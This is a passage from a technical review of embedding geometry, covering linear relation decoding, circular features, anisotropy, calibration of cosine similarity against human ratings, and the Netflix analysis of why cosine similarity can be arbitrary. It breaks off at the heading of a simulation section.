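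They demonstrated this on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, using code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a sequel by Park's group. The sequel extends the theory from contrasting pairs to single features, such as being an animal, and finds right angles between levels of a hierarchy. Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles for categories filled with random objects, and also when they replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones. Even joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

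The objection removes most of the evidence for the causal inner product, but it does not explain why the offsets within a concept agree with one another. Random offsets in 4,096 dimensions would not. Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary dot product also gave nearly perpendicular concepts in Llama 2. It did much worse in Gemma 2B, where only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

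Golechha and colleagues also note that the framework requires contrasts between single tokens, so it is unclear how it could define truthfulness or flattery. A pair can also stand for more than one concept. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also adjacent playing cards.

The theorems also rely on the formula for log odds, which holds only at the last layer, so Lee and colleagues warn against citing them in support of claims about earlier layers. In experiments, linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

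### Facts as matrices

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied the middle layers directly. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the", it builds up a vector s for Miles Davis and later a final vector o that yields "trumpet". Many non-linear steps separate the two. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, for a given relation, a single formula could replace them all:

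o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how o changes when s changes slightly. They computed W from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples. The constant vector b comes from the same examples, and β is a correction factor. An offset is the special case in which βW leaves s unchanged.

They tested each formula on new subjects. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same first token as the full model. Causality is how often running the formula backwards gives a change to s that switches the model's answer to another subject's answer, such as making GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, as it does for Cat Stevens.

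Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and found that 48% had a formula that was faithful for most subjects. Offsets alone did worse, as did a matrix fitted to eight examples by ordinary regression. The formula failed for companies and their chief executives, where no method exceeded 6% faithfulness. Missing knowledge does not explain the failures, because the researchers counted only facts that GPT-J gets right, including the names of 69 chief executives. The failures suggest that the model cannot linearly encode relations with a huge range of possible answers, such as people's names, within one layer.

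The matrices can also extract facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, whereas applying the matrix to the subject's vector ranked it first in 54%.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, suggest instead that the failures occur because the model has not seen the two names together often enough. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training data and computed the same matrices for 24 relations. A relation's causality score was consistently above 0.9 once its pairs had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose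 training they could follow step by step, this held whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. A model can answer factual questions correctly without this linear structure. OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions about stars and their constellations correctly, but the causality score was 44%. Those pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average.

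Word2vec analogies, by contrast, still work even if the two words of a pair never occur together, because the other words around each one indicate its gender. The words around a company's name indicate little about who runs it unless they include the person's name. Merullo and colleagues also measured frequency without altering the training data, so something correlated with frequency could be the cause. The models also answer questions about frequent facts most accurately.

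### Rotations instead of offsets

A matrix can also describe a rotation, which turns every vector about the origin and preserves lengths and angles. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, used rotations of GloVe vectors to represent the relations in the Google test. Rotations (with reflections allowed) gave the right word in 76.1% of cases, compared with 78.2% for average offsets and 79.8% for unrestricted matrices.

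These figures do not show that GloVe encodes gender as a rotation, because Ethayarajh fitted each rotation to imitate the offset. Ethayarajh added the relation's average offset to the vectors of 2,000 random words, then found the rotation that came closest to the result. The rotations did well, which shows that an analogy test can hardly distinguish a rotation from an offset. The fit is also doubtful because, if the random words' vectors averaged to zero, the best-fitting rotation would leave every word's vector unchanged. The comparison has no baseline that leaves the vectors unchanged, although Linzen had shown how well a word's nearest neighbour alone can do.

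Rotations suit text encoders that scale every vector to length 1 better than offsets do, because adding an offset changes the length. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, used rotations to predict how a sentence's embedding changes when someone negates the sentence, makes it conditional or makes it more polite. They rotated each pair of embeddings so that the original sentence landed on the same reference point, averaged the steps from there to the altered sentences, and rotated the average step back to a new sentence. For negation, across seven languages and three encoders, the average cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.788. That figure is hard to interpret alone, since the original sentence may already have a high cosine with its negation. For small changes, their method is almost the same as averaging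 ordinary offsets.

### The days of the week

For some relations a constant offset is impossible. If adding a vector v turned each day of the week into the next, then adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday. So 7v would be zero, v would be zero, and all seven days would have the same vector. A circle solves the problem. If day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

then turning by a seventh of a circle, about 51 degrees, always gives the next day.

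Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for days of the week and months of the year in the middle layers of the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction. They also list reports of spirals for numbers and of concentric layers for a token's position in a recurrent network.

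The circle still lies in a plane, so two projections are enough to identify the day. Yao and colleagues therefore treat it as linear but not one-dimensional. In their view, the hypothesis holds if a feature can occupy a subspace of several dimensions, but then finding one direction for a feature does not prove that the feature has no others.

Another result suggests that a model can encode a relation between two domains without any shared direction. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared words for states of water with Celsius temperatures in Gemma 2 2B. The step from "icy water" to "boiling water" should match the step from 1 to 100 °C, but such matching steps were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07. However, when two steps between water words were similar to each other, the matching temperature steps tended to be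 similar to each other too. The Spearman correlation between these similarities was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for random matchings. A test based on offsets would miss this partly shared structure because the matching steps point in different directions.

### A near-perfect score on BATS, and what arithmetic guarantees

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, apply a broader definition of a linear relation to all 40 relations of BATS. They join the vectors of two words into one vector (a, b) and look for a matrix M that maps it to zero exactly when the words are related. A relation is linear in this sense, for example, if some matrix B turns every a into its partner b, because b − Ba is then zero.

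Few relations will fit exactly, so they choose M to minimize the error, which is the average squared length of M(a, b) over related pairs, while keeping the squared length at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and used all other combinations of the same words as unrelated pairs. Besides GloVe, they tested two language models that read text in both directions, RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT.

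| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word formation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that all three models encode inflection and word formation linearly, that relations in which words have several partners are harder to encode, and that the two newer models are more linear than GloVe. But simple counting can produce most of this pattern whatever the vectors contain. The argument below follows from their definition but is not in their paper.

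GloVe vectors have 300 numbers, so a matrix can send up to 300 linearly independent vectors to any chosen targets. The word-formation relations have between 101 and 202 pairs each, so if every word has its own partner, some matrix B turns each a into exactly the right b. Then b − Ba is zero for all related pairs and not zero for the others, and multiplying it by a large enough number puts every unrelated pair above 1. (If a word has two partners that it shares with no other word, a matrix from b to a works instead.) The error is therefore 0 even with randomly paired words or random vectors. RoBERTa and ModernBERT have longer vectors, which makes a perfect fit even easier.

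The encyclopedic relations have at most 284 pairs, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain their errors. The reason is that their words share partners. Suppose a and a′ are both related to b, and a′ is also related to b′, but a is not. Then

(a, b′) = (a, b) − (a′, b) + (a′, b′)

For countries and languages, for instance,

(Britain, Hindi) = (Britain, English) − (India, English) + (India, Hindi)

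If M turns the three true pairs into zero, it must also turn the false pair into zero, whatever the vectors are. If the false pair is to stay at 1 or more, the errors of the three true pairs must add up to at least 1/3. A perfect score is therefore impossible with this list of pairs.

This also explains why three very different models had nearly the same error on one relation between opposites (0.331 for GloVe, 0.325 for RoBERTa and 0.326 for ModernBERT). When the word vectors are independent, M can map each one to any point, so the smallest possible error depends only on which words are paired and is the same for every model. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues search only some of the possible matrices, so small differences can remain. Some dictionary relations involve more words than GloVe has dimensions. On these, the newer models' longer vectors give them an advantage that may have nothing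 to do with meaning.

Inflection could still be linear, and other tests indicate that it largely is, but an error of 0 is not evidence for it. A fair test would fit M to some of the pairs and apply it to the rest, as Hernandez and colleagues did with new subjects, and would repeat the procedure on shuffled pairs.

### What a testable claim has to include

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis in its usual form cannot be proved wrong. The circles show that not all features are directions, so most researchers rely on the weaker claim that some are. They can then dismiss any counterexample as not being one of those features.

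They propose that researchers state which model, layer, feature and dataset a claim covers, and how much error it tolerates. Researchers should also say whether a linear formula can only extract the feature or whether the model uses it to produce its output; showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. The result can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

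By this standard, the claim that Llama 2 represents gender linearly is too vague to test. Park and colleagues' evidence supports the narrower claim that, at the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the offsets of 11 pairs of single-token words align more closely with one another than with those of random pairs.

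## Cosine similarity against human ratings, from BERT to current text encoders

Offsets and directions can encode meaning even in a space where angles mean little, so whether cosine similarity measures closeness of meaning has to be tested separately. Researchers test this by asking people to rate how similar pairs of words or sentences are in meaning, then comparing the ratings with the cosines. Current text encoders rank sentence pairs by similarity in nearly the same order as people do. The cosine values are much harder to interpret, because a cosine of 0.8 can indicate near-paraphrases with one encoder and barely related sentences with another.

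### What people rate

WordSim-353, a set of word pairs from 2001, was the most popular test for years. Raters scored each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (very closely related) and were told to count opposites as similar. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) object in *SimLex-999* that such ratings measure association, or relatedness, rather than similarity. "Coffee" and "cup" were rated 6.8, higher than "car" and "train", so a model that correctly treats coffee and cup as dissimilar gets a lower score.

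For their own test, Hill and colleagues recruited 500 Americans. To explain similarity, they told participants that cup and mug are synonyms, alligator and crocodile are nearly synonyms, and car and tyre are related but not similar. About 50 participants rated each of 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives on a slider from 0 to 6. On the published scale, which runs to 10, "student" and "pupil" score 9.40, and "smart" and "dumb" score 0.60. When another 100 people rated the WordSim pairs under these instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07, so the wording of the instructions changes what the ratings measure.

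Raters also disagree with each other. The average Spearman correlation between two raters was 0.61 on WordSim-353 and 0.67 on SimLex-999. A model can exceed these figures because researchers compare it with the average of many raters, which is less noisy than any one rater's scores. The best models of the time reached 0.71 on WordSim-353. Word2vec had the best result on SimLex-999, at 0.414, and every model scored lower on the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Narrowing word2vec's context from ten words to two, which should favour similarity, made almost no difference, but training on grammatical dependencies instead of neighbouring words helped.

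For sentences, the standard test is the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) Benchmark. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, assembled its 8,628 sentence pairs from news, picture captions and internet forums. People rated each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). A 4 means that only unimportant details differ, as when two captions describe two boys playing a video game but only one mentions the couch they are on. A 1 means that the sentences share only a topic. For the pairs they added in 2017, Cer and colleagues averaged the ratings of five crowd workers.

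### How well cosine reproduces the order

Cosine became the default partly because it did best in early comparisons. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of word vectors built from counts, cites a 2007 study by Bullinaria and Levy that compared cosine with five distance measures on four word tasks and found it best overall.

Cosine similarity now matches human ratings of sentence pairs much better than it used to, mostly because the vectors have improved. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports Spearman correlations between cosines and ratings on the STS Benchmark of 0.51 for GloVe, 0.65 for word2vec and 0.85 for GTE, a current text encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports correlations between 0.813 and 0.864 for six widely used encoders on the benchmark's 1,379 test pairs. A single cosine now does about as well as the best system of 2017, or better.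 That system used four neural networks and three models with hand-designed features, and had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 on the same test pairs.

This is good evidence that cosine can rank ordinary sentence pairs. But the benchmark mixes paraphrases with pairs about entirely different things, and telling those apart is the easy part of the task. Any two of Tacheny's encoders rank two sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of the possible comparisons, so even encoders with similar correlations make different mistakes.

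### A number that every vector shares

Suppose two texts have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their dot product is 100 and both have length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. If every text has 10 as its first coordinate, that coordinate makes the texts look alike without helping to distinguish them, which is a simple case of anisotropy.

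A constant coordinate like this spoils the values but not necessarily the order. Suppose every vector consists of the shared 10 and a remainder of length 1. If two remainders have cosine r, the full vectors have cosine

(100 + r)/101

As r goes from −1 to 1, the score goes only from 0.98 to 1, but a pair with a higher r still has a higher score.

Cosine ranks pairs less accurately when the large coordinate varies between texts for reasons unrelated to meaning. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have identical remainders, but their cosine is 21/√505, or 0.93, which is lower than the 0.99 of the original pair, whose remainders are at right angles.

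One repair, *centring*, subtracts the average vector of a large collection of texts from every vector. If that average is (10, 0, 0), the cosine of the original pair falls from 0.99 to 0. Subtraction doesn't change how much a coordinate varies, so centring does little about one that varies widely. Another repair, *standardising*, centres the vectors and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally.

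*Whitening* goes further and removes correlations between coordinates. If μ is the average vector and C the covariance matrix, the new vector is

C^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening finds the perpendicular directions along which the centred vectors vary most, then divides the coordinates along each one by their standard deviation. This risks magnifying directions that varied little because they held mostly noise. *All-but-the-top* avoids this by centring the vectors and deleting only the few directions with the most variance. All these repairs change the vectors, so anyone who has stored millions of embeddings must recompute them, as Tacheny points out.

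### From a narrow cone to a few dimensions

If word vectors were spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between two random words would average 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found an average of about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and nearly 1 in the last layer. The average was also well above 0 in almost all layers of BERT and of ELMo, an earlier model built on recurrent networks. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

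A raw cosine from such a layer can't be interpreted without a baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words before comparing layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the cone comes from a few coordinates. The cosine of u and v is the sum of uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|) over all dimensions, and they averaged each dimension's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The four transformers in the table have 768 dimensions each.

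| Model | Mean cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

A dimension that contributes a large share of the average cosine might still be harmless, as with the constant 10. To check, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dimension with the largest share and tested whether the same pairs were still similar. The new cosines explained 99.8% of the variance in the old ones for word2vec but only 4.6% for layer 11 of BERT, so in that layer one of the 768 dimensions almost entirely determines which tokens count as similar.

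That number has little to do with meaning. The dominating dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to whether a token came first in the text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though it mattered more in BERT. In GPT-2 and XLNet, cosine therefore mostly measured something the models hardly used to predict words.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the repairs on four sets of human word ratings, including WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. Standardising improved agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominating dimensions vary a great deal, as the example with (2, 1, 0) would suggest. After standardising, cosines from the last layers matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers. The last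 layers therefore retain information about word meaning that earlier researchers, relying on cosines, had concluded was lost.

A low cosine can also mislead, because nearly perpendicular vectors can hold much the same information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares two vectors that the same model produces for each sentence, the average over its tokens and the vector at the special marker token. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, the two were almost perpendicular, yet linear classifiers trained on either kind did about equally well on average at tasks in morphology, syntax and semantics. In RoBERTa the two vectors had a high cosine, but their results on some tasks differed widely. People don't normally compare vectors produced in two different ways, so these results have little bearing on ranking sentences by cosine.

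### Frequent words

Word frequency also distorts cosines. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that in static vectors, words of similar frequency are closer together than their meanings justify, and some words become hubs, with a high cosine to very many others.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT embeddings are too low for frequent words. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as "avoid" does in "Avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball". Zhou and colleagues predicted "same" when the cosine of the word's two contextual embeddings was at least 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on the training pairs. Among pairs for the most frequent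 tenth of the words, the experts had labelled 54% as the same, but the cosine rule labelled only 25% as the same.

Frequent words tend to have more senses, but this does not seem to fully explain the gap. It remained within the pairs labelled "same", and also when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. The gap also appeared in a second dataset, where people had rated pairs of different words on a scale from 1 to 10.

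Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and computed the smallest ball that contains all ten embeddings. The radius of the ball had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The more widely a word's embeddings are scattered, the smaller the fraction that falls within a given angle of some other vector. They worked this argument out only in two dimensions and concede that it does not explain why a frequent word has low cosines with itself. A likely reason is that frequent words occur in more varied contexts. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most context-dependent embeddings, although they have few distinct senses.

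Adding word frequency to a linear formula that predicts the human ratings from the cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that shortens each vector according to the word's frequency, and reports that it corrects the underestimate. These results are for single words in BERT. The size of the effect in text encoders is an open question, because they average over many tokens and have usually had contrastive training.

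### When another measure beats cosine

If a few dimensions dominate cosine, a measure less sensitive to large values might do better. Researchers have proposed many such measures, with conflicting results. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, June 2026) tested 19 measures on 19 encoders and 7 datasets. The encoders ranged from small models trained for sentence comparison to language models with 7 billion parameters and no such training.

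The best alternative's advantage over cosine similarity depended on how an encoder's variance was distributed across its dimensions. Parupudi called an encoder anisotropic if its single most variable dimension held more than 1% of its total variance. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in Spearman correlation on the nine anisotropic encoders, but by only 0.001 on the other ten.

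The measures that did best limit the influence of large coordinates. The best one replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks, so a top-ranked coordinate of 3,000 has no more influence than one just above the next largest. It gained 0.053 on its own, so the advantage does not come from choosing whichever of many measures happened to score highest. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, gained 0.028. One difference of 10 counts as much as ten differences of 1 in Manhattan distance, but as much as a hundred in Euclidean distance, which squares the differences. Cosine also gives large coordinates extra weight because it uses squares and products.

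Parupudi's definition of anisotropy is narrower than Ethayarajh's, and the difference matters:

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random texts | Share of variance in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| BERT | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large has higher cosines between random texts than BERT, but no single dimension dominates its variance. As in the example with the constant 10, the scores bunch together but keep their order, so a different measure has nothing to correct. Consistent with this, the gain from switching measures had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in one dimension (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case), but only 0.69 with the mean cosine of random texts.

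Model size does not explain which encoders gain from replacing cosine similarity with another measure. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067, but SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is just as large, gained 0.004. Vector length does not explain it either, since scaling all vectors to length 1 left the gains unchanged. Training is harder to rule out, because most of the anisotropic encoders are plain language models and most of the others had contrastive training. Parupudi relies on two exceptions to argue that geometry, rather than training, explains the gains. E5-Mistral had contrastive training but is anisotropic and benefits from other measures. Multilingual BERT had no contrastive training, but its vectors are well spread and it does not benefit.

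### The removal test

Parupudi deleted the dominant directions to test whether they cause the problem. In the nine anisotropic encoders, removing the direction with the most variance cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%, and removing the top ten cut it by 87%. Cosine's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the ten well-spread encoders, the same deletion lowered that correlation by 0.014, so their leading directions hold information about meaning.

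Deleting any ten directions might have this effect, so Parupudi also removed ten random ones, which reduced the advantage only from 0.055 to 0.049. This control is weaker than it sounds, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually contains very little of the variance. The comparison shows that the high-variance directions matter, but not whether they do harm because they dominate the sum or because of what they represent. As Parupudi acknowledges, deleting a direction removes both possible causes. The texts were also short and mostly English.

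The repair raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417, closing about a third of the gap to the well-spread encoders, which averaged 0.602. The rest of the gap probably reflects training, since most of the anisotropic models were not trained to place matching texts together.

For users of current text encoders, replacing cosine with another formula is hardly worth the trouble. Ai's recos divides the dot product by the largest value it could take if the coordinates of both vectors could be reordered. Two vectors then score 1 whenever their coordinates have the same rank order, even if the vectors are not proportional. Recos beat cosine in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, but on average by only 0.29 points on a 100-point scale. Switching from word2vec to GTE while still using cosine gained 16.5 points.

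Even with good encoders and a good measure, some pairs are ranked in the wrong order. Across Parupudi's ten well-spread encoders, cosine had an average correlation of 0.857 on the STS Benchmark but only 0.236 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but are not always paraphrases. PAWS has only yes-or-no labels, which limits the Spearman correlation to about 0.87, still far above 0.236.

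### What a cosine of 0.8 means

Many programs use the cosine's value, not just to rank pairs but to make decisions. A semantic cache, for instance, reuses a stored answer if a new question is close enough to an old one, and a common cut-off is 0.8. Tacheny compared cosines with the STS ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 for one encoder, which is almost a 4 on the original scale. For another encoder, the average was 0.189, or about a 1, the rating for sentences that share only a topic.

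A fixed threshold therefore gives very different results from one encoder to the next. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or above. The table shows the share of pairs that each encoder scored at 0.8 or above, and the percentage of those pairs that people also rated that highly. The last column gives the same percentage after the correction described below.

| Encoder | Spearman | Pairs accepted at 0.8 | Correct among accepted | Correct after calibration |
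|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

E5-base ranks the pairs best but has almost the worst results at this threshold. It accepts 82.6% of all pairs, and only 29.6% of those are truly similar. It does catch practically every similar pair (24.4% of all pairs). All-mpnet is too strict and misses almost half of the similar pairs.

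The contrastive loss helps to explain why encoders differ so much. It stays the same if the cosines of the right passage and all the wrong ones rise by the same amount, so it doesn't require unrelated texts to score 0. E5 was trained with the constant τ in the loss set to 0.01, so a lead of only 0.1 in cosine gives the right passage e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight of a wrong one. An encoder can therefore reach a low loss while all its cosines stay high. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that in some linear models, the training objective doesn't even determine a unique set of cosines.

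### Correcting the values without changing the order

Tacheny's remedy leaves the vectors alone and translates the scores. For each encoder, it fits an increasing function g that turns a cosine s into an estimate of the human rating. The simplest version is

g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where a stretches the band in which the encoder's scores lie and b shifts it. The fitting procedure chooses the a and b that minimise the squared difference between g(s) and the ratings of the benchmark's 5,749 training pairs.

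As an invented example, suppose an encoder with widely spread scores gets a = 6 and b = −3.6, and one with bunched scores gets a = 24 and b = −20.6. A cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.77 for the first encoder and 0.20 for the second. The second encoder needs a cosine of about 0.91 to reach 0.77.

On the test pairs, this calibration made the six encoders almost interchangeable. The average gap between scores and ratings, measured over groups of pairs with similar scores, ranged from 0.042 to 0.359 before calibration and was at most 0.039 afterwards. At a threshold of 0.8, 80% to 85% of the accepted pairs were correct with every encoder. Two other, more flexible types of increasing function gave similar results, except at the top of the scale. The simple formula's maximum score is below 1, and none of its scores on the test pairs reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept none of them.

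Since g is increasing, accepting every pair with a calibrated score above 0.8 is the same as setting a particular raw threshold for each encoder. Calibration finds those thresholds from data and puts them on a common scale. A developer who uses a single encoder could get the same decisions by tuning its raw threshold.

The scale depends on the ratings used to fit it. Tacheny applied the fitted functions unchanged to SICK-R and STR-2022, two datasets in which people had rated how related sentences are. The calibrated scores of all six encoders were too low, and calibration made the fit worse for the encoders whose raw cosines had already been close to the ratings. For all-mpnet on STR-2022, the average gap grew from 0.046 to about 0.14. One possible reason is that sentences can be related without meaning the same thing, a distinction Hill and colleagues drew for words, so they get higher ratings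 for relatedness than for similarity. The sentences also differed between the datasets, so Tacheny could not isolate the cause. The encoders remained comparable with one another because their scores were all off in the same direction.

Calibrating cosine scores with an increasing function cannot correct a wrong ranking. If an encoder gives a sentence a cosine of 0.95 with its negation and 0.90 with a true paraphrase, calibration can change the scores to 0.8 and 0.6, or to 0.3 and 0.2, but the negation will still score higher. For the same reason, calibration reduced the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to about 0.075 but no further. When two encoders rank two sentence pairs in opposite orders, at least one encoder is wrong, and correcting it requires different vectors or a different way of comparing them.

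## The Netflix result: one trained model, many cosine similarities

Comparisons with human ratings show how well cosine similarity works for a particular encoder, but not whether its training gave the angles any meaning. Steck and colleagues at Netflix studied recommenders, which predict what each user will watch, using models simple enough to solve exactly. They found that training determines the dot products between users and items but can leave the angles between items undetermined. The same two items in one trained model can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.8, 0 or −0.8 without any change in the model's predictions.

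### Two training objectives

The data form a table X that records what each user has watched, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model consists of two matrices, A and B, each with one row of k numbers per item. Each row of B is an item's embedding. Adding up the rows of A for everything a user has watched gives that user's embedding, so XA contains all the user embeddings. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings, and training adjusts A and B to bring the table of predictions, XABᵀ, close to X.

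A penalty on large numbers keeps the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions:

Joint penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose we multiply each column of A by some positive number and divide the same column of B by it. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, A becomes AD, B becomes BD⁻¹, and their product is

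(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The joint-penalty objective depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so every choice of D gives an equally good solution. The separate penalties apply to the user and item embeddings individually, so D changes their total. The joint penalty is a realistic choice because it is equivalent to dropout, a common technique that randomly deletes inputs during training, and in earlier experiments models trained with it predicted new data better than models trained with the separate penalties.

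### A worked example

Take two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users with embeddings (6, 3) and (6, −3). The model predicts scores of 9 and 3 for the first user and 3 and 9 for the second. All four rows of this table give those same predictions:

| Change | Items | Users | Cosine of the items | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (6, 3), (6, −3) | 0 | 94 |
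| Items' first axis × 3 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (2, 3), (2, −3) | 0.8 | 46 |
| Items' second axis × 3 | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (6, 1), (6, −1) | −0.8 | 94 |
| Smallest sum of squares | (2.45, 1.73), (2.45, −1.73) | (2.45, 1.73), (2.45, −1.73) | 0.33 | 36 |

When an axis of the item embeddings grows threefold, the same axis of the user embeddings shrinks to a third. If two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), stretching the first axis by a factor s gives them a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1.

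The last column is what the separate penalties charge for (before multiplying by λ), and it picks out a single solution. On one axis, let P be the sum of the users' squared entries and Q that of the items. Stretching the items by s changes the total to

P/s² + Qs²

This is smallest when s⁴ = P/Q, which makes the two terms equal. On the first axis, P is 72 and Q is 2, so s² is 6. On the second, P is 18 and Q is again 2, so s² is 3. The cosine is then (6 − 3)/(6 + 3), or 1/3. Rotating all the embeddings together would change neither the penalty nor any of the cosines.

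### When every item has cosine 0 with every other

The most extreme case arises when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items. The best solution under the joint penalty is then

ABᵀ = VΛVᵀ

where V is a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Λ is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the strength of the i-th pattern in the data. We are free to choose how to divide Λ between A and B. If all of it goes to A, then B = V, and the table of cosines between items is

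VVᵀ = I

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each item is similar only to itself. If all of Λ goes to B instead, the cosines between items are generally not zero.

In the small example, an equivalent layout puts each item on its own axis, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and uses the predictions, (9, 3) and (3, 9), as the user embeddings. Ranking the items for one user by cosine still gives the same order as the predictions, so someone who checked only the recommendations would not notice that the similarities between items are useless.

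Practical recommenders use far fewer dimensions than items, and a 50-dimensional space can contain at most 50 mutually perpendicular vectors. The cosine similarities between different items therefore can't all be zero, but the dimensions can still be rescaled.

### The simulation

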